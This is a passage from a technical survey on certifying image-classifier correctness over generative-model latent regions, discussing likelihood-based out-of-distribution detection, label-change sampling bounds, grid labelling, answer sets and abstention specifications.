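A likelihood can be a poor guide to realism. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers were more likely under the flow by about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single flat colour were more likely still, at 0.59.

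Other kinds of density model had the same fault, as did flows that change volume by a constant factor, which include VeriFlow. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate explanation for those flows. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so the approximation predicts a likelihood at least as high for house numbers, whatever weights the flow has learned. A region built to hold the most likely 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs would probably also contain most house numbers.

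The effect is one-way, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models (2019)* found that simple images generally get high likelihoods and complicated ones get low likelihoods. Simple images from other datasets only make the proof harder. Leaving out real images is a bigger problem for the certificate. If the region excludes the least likely 10% of real photographs, those are probably the most cluttered ones, on which f may be most likely to fail.

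The 100-dimensional example helps explain why the most likely images can be so unlike the data. A normal distribution has its highest density at the centre, yet almost no vector drawn from the distribution lies near there. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihoods are typical of the training data, so that unusually high ones also count as suspicious. This test detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. Applying the same idea in the latent space would mean verifying a hollow shell instead of a solid ball, and a verifier that works with boxes would have to cut the shell into many pieces.

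Recent work has improved detection mostly by no longer relying on pixel likelihoods. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a modern diffusion model still assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. When they instead modelled the features that a classifier extracts from the images, the likelihoods separated the two datasets much better. On ImageNet, the result depended heavily on the network that supplied the features. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, the detector also accepted 32% of out-of-distribution ones with features from DINOv2, and 80% with features from MAE.

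*The Signal in the Noise (2026)* runs a flow backwards and tests whether the resulting latent vector looks like a random draw from the normal distribution, which resembles the checks on VeriFlow. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection (2026)* scores batches of images, so it can't pick out one bad image in a latent region. These detectors are better than raw likelihood, but using one in a proof would require bounding its score over the whole region, which would take a lot of computation with a feature network as large as DINOv2. Tests of these detectors also mostly use real photographs from other collections, which may be easier or harder to recognise than a generator's own artefacts.

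### Discriminators and average quality scores

Training a GAN also produces a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. One could require the perception network to be correct only where that estimate is high. Verifiers can handle the combination, at least for small networks. The contest benchmark on matching distances, described by Ladner and colleagues, already joins a generator to its discriminator, but a proof on that benchmark does not establish whether the image looks real.

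A discriminator's realism scores would be hard to rely on. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, so the remaining faults are often ones it doesn't detect. The generated images used to train the discriminator also come from typical latent vectors, so there is little reason to trust its scores for images from the corners of a latent box.

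Researchers usually report a generator's quality as a single number, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, they pass many real and generated images through a network, fit a normal distribution to each set of features, and measure the distance between the two distributions. A low FID means the generated images resemble real ones on average. If one image in a million is broken, a sample of 50,000 will contain no broken images about 95% of the time, and a single broken image would barely change the FID. The sample also comes from the generator's usual latent distribution, which may have little in common with the box the verifier checks.

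FID can get worse as the share of realistic images rises. When Tanielian and colleagues discarded the fastest-changing 20% of digits, precision improved but FID rose from 24.3 to 33.1. This may be partly because the remaining digits were less varied, which also raises FID. Someone choosing a generator for a certificate would want separate measures of realism and variety, because the two properties affect the proof differently.

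Fijalkow instead allows for some bad images in the specification. In his work with Mohit Kumar Gupta, five people looked at 100 generated digits. They correctly identified 96, and the other four were rubbish or misread. The specification therefore requires f to be right throughout a small neighbourhood for only a share 1 − δ of random latent vectors, where δ could be about 0.04. This stops a few bad images from blocking the result, but a network could also meet the specification by giving the intended answer on all the rubbish and failing on 4% of the good digits.

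### Realistic images with the wrong label

Even a perfect test of realism would not establish whether an image's label is correct. Most of the valid house numbers that Sinvad produced from 5s were good pictures of other digits, and both validators had accepted all of them. Improving the generator can make such changes harder to notice. If a region joins two classes across a gap, an engineer can at least see from the unrealistic images in the gap that something has gone wrong. But every image between a 4 and a 9 could be plausible handwriting, in which case a test of realism would reject none of them.

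A model trained on a single class does better, because an image that really is typical of 0s is a 0. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a separate flow for each digit, but the region for 0s probably still contains foreign images. Some of these could be other digits, so it may be wrong to require the answer 0 throughout the region. An engineer can easily check this with labelled images, by running the flow backwards on every 6 in MNIST and seeing whether any of the latent vectors fall inside the region. If any do, the region contains a class change. If none do, the region could still contain other 6s, since MNIST has only a few thousand.

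## Proofs about every image from labels checked on a sample

Checking a few thousand digits cannot show that a latent region is free of wrong labels, but a random sample can limit how common they are. Suppose an engineer draws 300 angles at random from the rotated 6's region of 0 to 80 degrees, and people label the 300 images. If the label had changed on 1% of the region, the chance that all 300 images would still be 6s is

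0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

So if people call every one of them a 6, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the label has changed on less than about 1% of the region, counting images with no label as changed. A certified network outputs 6 throughout the region, so it is wrong exactly where the label has changed, and the same limit applies to its error rate.

In general, if none of n checked labels has changed, the limit is about 3/n, however many latent dimensions the region has. One changed label among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6% and also shows that every network certified on the region makes an error. The engineer could then cut the region back, but would need a new sample, because the choice of where to cut depended on the old one.

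The limit assumes that the labellers notice changes. If they catch only half of them, the limit is 2%. The limit also applies only to latent vectors drawn uniformly from the region, and real images may be distributed differently. Suppose a latent axis gradually closes the top of a 4, and people read a 9 on the last 0.6% of the range. A sample of 300 misses that stretch about 16% of the time. If a tenth of the digits that reach the mail sorter fall in that stretch, the certified network misreads that tenth. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. An engineer who knows the profile can draw the 300 images from it.

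*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* nearly collected such a sample, with 2,000 generated chest X-rays at each latent radius for its realism survey. If radiologists had also confirmed that all 2,000 showed the intended condition, the share of wrong labels at that radius would have been below about 0.15%. The verifier failed to certify the pneumonia detector on 2% of test X-rays at a radius of 0.5 and on 43% at 2.0. At 0.5, the smallest radius, the unknown share of wrong labels may well matter more than the 2% that failed certification.

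### What the proof adds to a test

A simple test gives the same number without a proof. If the engineer runs f on the 300 labelled images and f gets all of them right, its error rate on the region is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The test takes seconds and works for networks far too large to verify.

In the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, the procedure searched every cell for failures before computing any bounds, and uniform random sampling found most of the failing runs. The proofs then showed that every cell without a known failure was safe. The search alone would therefore have given the right answer for every cell, though nobody could have known beforehand that it had missed no unsafe cells. The whole analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours.

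A proof has a clearer advantage when the same labels have to serve many networks. If an engineer tests 20 networks on the same 300 images, each has a chance of passing by luck. For the upper limits on all 20 error rates to hold together with 95% confidence, each limit has to rise to about 2%, and with 1,000 networks to about 3.2%. If developers tune a network on those images, the test no longer gives a limit on its error rate, because the network may have learned the 300 answers.

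The 1% limit on changed labels doesn't depend on the network, so it applies to every network certified on the region, even one trained later by someone who has seen all 300 labels. But these networks all give the same answer throughout the region, so they are wrong on the same images and combining them doesn't reduce the errors.

This advantage lasts only while the generator, the region and the specified label stay the same. It also shrinks when each test photograph has its own region, because 300 labels for each of 500 regions would come to 150,000. Another plan needs only 300 labels in total: pick a region at random, pick an image at random within it, and repeat this 300 times. If none of the 300 labels has changed, the share of images with changed labels, averaged across the 500 regions, is below about 1%. If the verifier certifies f on only 60% of the regions, all of the changed labels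 could be in those regions, so the limit for them is about 1.7%.

### Rare answers

A proof also excludes failures that a sample would almost certainly miss. If f wrongly outputs 5 on one image in a million, a random sample of 300 images has a 99.97% chance of including no such image.

But checking whether f always outputs 6 takes no labels. An engineer can run f on three million unlabelled images, and if the answer never changes, f departs from 6 on less than about one image in a million, with 95% confidence. The network can be wrong only where its own answer departs from 6 or where the correct label does, so

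error rate of f ≤ share where f departs from y + share where the label departs from y.

With three million unlabelled images and 300 labelled ones, the sum is about 1.0001%. A proof reduces the first share to zero, which lowers the sum to 1%. For someone who cares about the average error rate, more labels would help far more than a proof.

The proof matters more when rare images don't occur at random. An attacker can search for the one image in a million, and a control system can repeatedly drift into the same narrow range of states. Even without an attacker or drift, a camera that takes 20 frames a second produces a million frames in about 14 hours. In these cases the remaining 1% of doubtful labels is just as worrying, since an attacker can search for those images too. The proof is therefore most useful when there is reason to think the label never changes.

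### A reason that covers every image

If only the camera moves around a fixed mug, the label stays the same, so the changed share is zero and a certificate proves that f is right on every image in the region. No test on a finite sample could prove that. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* takes a similar approach to measured quantities. It derives limits on pose error from geometry, while other methods assume a limit or estimate one from data.

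The 300 labels are still worth collecting because they test the argument for a constant label. A mislabelled scene or a faulty generator would probably affect many images at once, so a small sample would reveal it. Both the sample and the argument could miss a fault confined to a tiny part of the region.

For ordinary photographs, researchers sometimes rely on r-separation, the property that images with different labels are at least 2r apart in pixel space. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out that a constant answer supports a claim about reliability only if it is the true label. The paper assumes r-separation with r larger than the usual verified radius. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the same property to give each small cell of the input space a single label, so one labelled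 image settles the label of its whole cell. The method can also take a cell's label from a majority vote of predictions, in which case network predictions again define the right answer.

If the generator changes an image by at most L per unit of latent distance, the property carries over to latent space, and latent vectors with different labels are at least 2r/L apart. In the rotation example, people see a 6 up to 80 degrees and a 9 from 130, so the two labels are 50 degrees apart. Labeling the image at 40 degrees as a 6 rules out a 9 anywhere from 0 to 80 degrees, because every angle in that range is within 40 degrees of the labeled image and a 9 must be at least 50 degrees from any 6.

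That inference doesn't rule out images with no label. Separation depends on them, because a continuous path from one digit to another keeps the two labels apart only if a stretch of images with no label lies between them. If people switch directly from 3 to 8 at some point on a path, the distance between the labels is zero. Estimates of r from a dataset also tend to be too high, because adding images can lower the smallest distance between differently labelled images but never raise it, and a generator adds infinitely many.

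### Labelling a grid

Without such a property, an engineer can place the labelled images on a regular grid, provided that the regions where the label changes are never too narrow. Let B be a box, and suppose that every image in B whose label differs from the original lies in a smaller box inside B, with sides of at least w, where all the labels differ from the original. If the grid points are no more than w apart along each axis and reach close enough to the edges of B, every such smaller box contains a grid point. So if people give every grid image the original label, every image in B has that label.

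For the 6 between 0 and 80 degrees, labels every 8 degrees from 4 to 76 are enough if every misread stretch is at least 8 degrees wide. If the loop breaks up only between 46 and 49 degrees, no labeled angle falls in that range and the error goes undetected. Neither the generator nor a slowly changing image guarantees a minimum width, because a stretch that only just crosses the boundary between two labels can be arbitrarily short.

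The cost rises steeply with the number of latent dimensions:

| Latent dimensions | Labels at 10 points per axis | Time at 6 seconds per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 10,000 | 17 hours |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,900 years |

The random sample contains 300 labels in every row, but the 1% of a region that could still be mislabeled can extend further along each axis as the number of dimensions grows. A square that covers 1% of a two-dimensional region spans a tenth of each axis, while a box that covers 1% of a ten-dimensional region spans 63% of each axis. A region that passed the 300-label check could therefore contain a long stretch of wrong labels in the direction of any one axis.

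Grids are practical for a specification with two physical variables, such as distance and angle. For a generator with 32 or 100 latent dimensions, the practical choices are a random sample, a structural argument, or a region restricted to a few chosen directions.

### Leaving out disputed cells

More labels won't help where people can't agree on the correct label. Between 80 and 130 degrees the rotated digit has no correct label, so an engineer has to decide what f should do there.

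The simplest option is to split the region, requiring the label 6 up to 80 degrees and 9 from 130 degrees, with no requirement in between. A network that agrees with people can then pass. But the certificate guarantees nothing between 80 and 130 degrees, where f could output 3 with complete confidence.

The engineer should choose the gap before running the verifier, using only people's answers. An engineer who can discard cells where the proof fails can certify almost any network on the rest. The certificate should also include the share of the region it leaves out, which here is 50 of 180 degrees, or 28%.

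Geng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cell that a verifier can't settle. A mixed cell contains some starting states that meet the requirement and some that violate it, so it has to be split along the boundary between them. A loose cell lies entirely on one side of the boundary, but the computed bounds are too wide to show it. Their method locates the boundary in mixed cells using simulations that take little compute, and splits loose cells along the variable that most affects the controller's actions. On a pole-balancing task with four state variables, this left 8.18% of the starting states undecided, compared with 21.88% from halving every dimension.

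A cell can also fail because its images don't all have the same label. A cell from 70 to 90 degrees fails as a region of 6s because people stop seeing a 6 partway through it, and no simulation can locate that point. An engineer who treats the cell as loose will spend computing time on a proof that an accurate network can't pass. It takes less work to show people a few images from a cell that keeps failing before splitting it further.

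### Allowing a set of answers

The specification can permit several answers in the gap instead of leaving it empty. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) develop this idea for satellite photographs in *Relaxing Local Robustness*. The dataset they use, EuroSAT, gives each small image one of ten labels, such as "highway" or "annual crop", but many images show a road through a field. The choice between the two labels is then arbitrary, so a network needn't keep them strictly apart.

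They look at the classes with the k highest scores, written Fᵏ(x), and allow up to K of them. An image x passes if, for some k ≤ K,

Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x) for every x′ within ε of x.

With K = 1, this is the usual requirement that the network's answer stay constant. With K = 3, its answer may switch between "highway" and "annual crop" as long as no other class can displace them. A stricter version also requires every label in the set to come from a group approved in advance.

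| Requirement on EuroSAT | Correct label provably in the set | Images not certified |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| "Highway" and "river" may join any class | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| The same, and the two crop classes may join each other | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| Any set of up to three | 90.8% | 7.3% |

The network trained for one answer could not be certified on 39% of the highway images. A network trained for sets of up to three answers was certified on 72% of those images. These certificates cover small pixel changes, but the same requirement makes sense for latent regions.

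Part of the improvement comes from proving a weaker guarantee, so it matters who chooses the sets. On CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 broader groups, 22% of the images certified with sets of up to five classes had a set that spanned more than one group. Leino and Fredrikson show examples where such a mixture looks reasonable, but approving the sets beforehand prevents a network from grouping whichever classes it confuses.

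For the rotated digit, the set of allowed labels has to change with the angle: 6 alone up to 80 degrees, 6 or 9 from 80 to 130, and 9 alone after that. If both labels were allowed over all 180 degrees, a network that read every upright 6 as a 9 would pass. Between 80 and 130 degrees, the network can switch from 6 to 9 at any angle, but it can't output another digit, such as 3. To prove this, the verifier has to show that at every angle in that range, the higher of the scores for 6 and 9 is above the score for every other digit.

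An image of a road through a field shows both a road and a field, but an image of a 6 lying on its side shows only one digit, and people can't tell which. Permitting either answer for the sideways digit lets the mail sorter guess.

### Requiring the network to abstain

A machine that can pass an envelope to a person shouldn't have to guess. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, add an "abstain" output to a classifier and train it so that a verifier can prove a combined property: every altered image gets either the original label or "abstain". If s stands for the scores, the proof has to show that, for every wrong class k and every image in the region,

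max(s_y, s_abstain) > s_k.

The method did better than ordinary interval training, especially for large pixel changes, but its error on CIFAR-10 was still high. With changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, the provable error was below 63.63%, and the error on unaltered photographs was already 55.6%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) used several abstain outputs and raised the provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5%. The training needed an extra term to keep all of the outputs in use, because otherwise the network relied on only a few.

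*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) shows for a two-class problem that an abstaining classifier can become more robust only by performing worse on normal inputs, whatever rule decides when it abstains. In the extreme case, a network that always abstains satisfies the combined property perfectly but classifies no images.

A specification for the rotated 6 therefore has to require an answer wherever the label is clear. It also needs some slack at the edges. If f had to output 6 up to exactly 80 degrees and abstain immediately afterwards, it would need to switch at precisely that angle. Stretches where either response is acceptable solve this:

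| Angle | Disputed cells left out | Sets of answers | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 degrees | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 60 to 80 degrees | 6 | 6 | 6 or abstain |
| 80 to 130 degrees | No requirement | 6 or 9 | Abstain |
| 130 to 150 degrees | 9 | 9 | 9 or abstain |
| 150 to 180 degrees | 9 | 9 | 9 |

For a mail sorter, the requirement in the last column is best if a network can meet it. Sets of answers suit images that have several correct labels.

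### Bounding a share of the region

A specification can also require f to give an answer on only a given share of the region. A verifier such as the one from Mirman and colleagues can check this, because it gives guaranteed bounds on the share of a segment where f gives that answer. This helps when the engineer knows that a few labels are wrong but not which ones. If f provably outputs 6 on at least 98% of a region, and the label has changed on at most 1%, f is right on at least 97% of it. An accurate network can pass this specification even when the region contains a class change, but it can't pass the invariance specification there.

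But a share measured over the whole half-turn can be badly misleading. People see a 6 on 44% of the angles and no digit they can name on another 28%, so a network that agrees with them outputs 6 on between 44% and 72% of the angles. A network that outputs 9 up to 80 degrees and 6 from there on has a 56% share of 6s, which is within those limits, yet it is wrong on every image that has a label. Shares are safer when the engineer sets them separately for each stretch where people agree.

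### Statistical limits inside formal proofs

Recent work combines sampling and proof more closely. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) uses randomised smoothing in latent space. The method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a latent vector many times and takes the network's most common answer. If one answer has a probability of at least p, a standard theorem guarantees that the smoothed answer stays the same within a latent distance of

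R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where a normal variable falls less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean with probability p. So a sample can support a statement about every point in a ball, because averaging prevents the smoothed answer from changing abruptly.

The theorem holds for any function, including people's labels. Suppose people label 300 images at angles drawn around 40 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and call all of them a 6. Then p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, and R is about 23 degrees. For every angle within 23 degrees of 40, most images drawn around that angle with the same standard deviation are 6s. But any single image could be an exception, so this doesn't justify giving every image the same label.

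For networks that label every pixel, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) notes that adding up a separate error probability for each pixel weakens the guarantee as images grow. Keeping the total below 1% for an image of 64 by 64 pixels requires each pixel's error probability to be below about 0.00024%. Label checks can easily avoid this problem by counting an image as changed if any of its pixels has a new label. Three hundred images without a change then give the usual 1% limit for whole images, although each image takes much longer to check.

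*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* sets a statistical limit on perception error for each region of the state space, and a proof can use these limits only if they all hold together. The method records the largest error in each region during each run, then picks a limit for region i that a new run should exceed with probability at most αᵢ. The chance of exceeding at least one limit is at most the sum of the αᵢ, so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − Σαᵢ. If a total allowance of 5% is shared equally among ten regions, each region needs at least 199 recorded runs for its limit to be finite.

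Here too, direct testing is a strong alternative to the proof. If 59 test runs all end safely, the chance of a crash is below 5% with 95% confidence. But the proof finds every state the system could reach, so an engineer can check any number of safety requirements against those states without recording more runs, much as one set of labels can serve many certified networks.

All of these limits assume that conditions stay the same. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure how well that assumption holds. From recorded runs, they calculate ranges for how often the perception network makes each kind of error. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour, 1 − β, that is consistent with those ranges. For a new environment, they collect fresh data and calculate the probability, 1 − γ,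 that its error rates still fall within the ranges. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. In their tests, which included a simulated car that locates itself from images, the check reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

A latent certificate supported by 300 labels has a similar nested form, but its confidence level covers only the labels of generated images. Extending the certificate to images from a real camera requires separate evidence, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.
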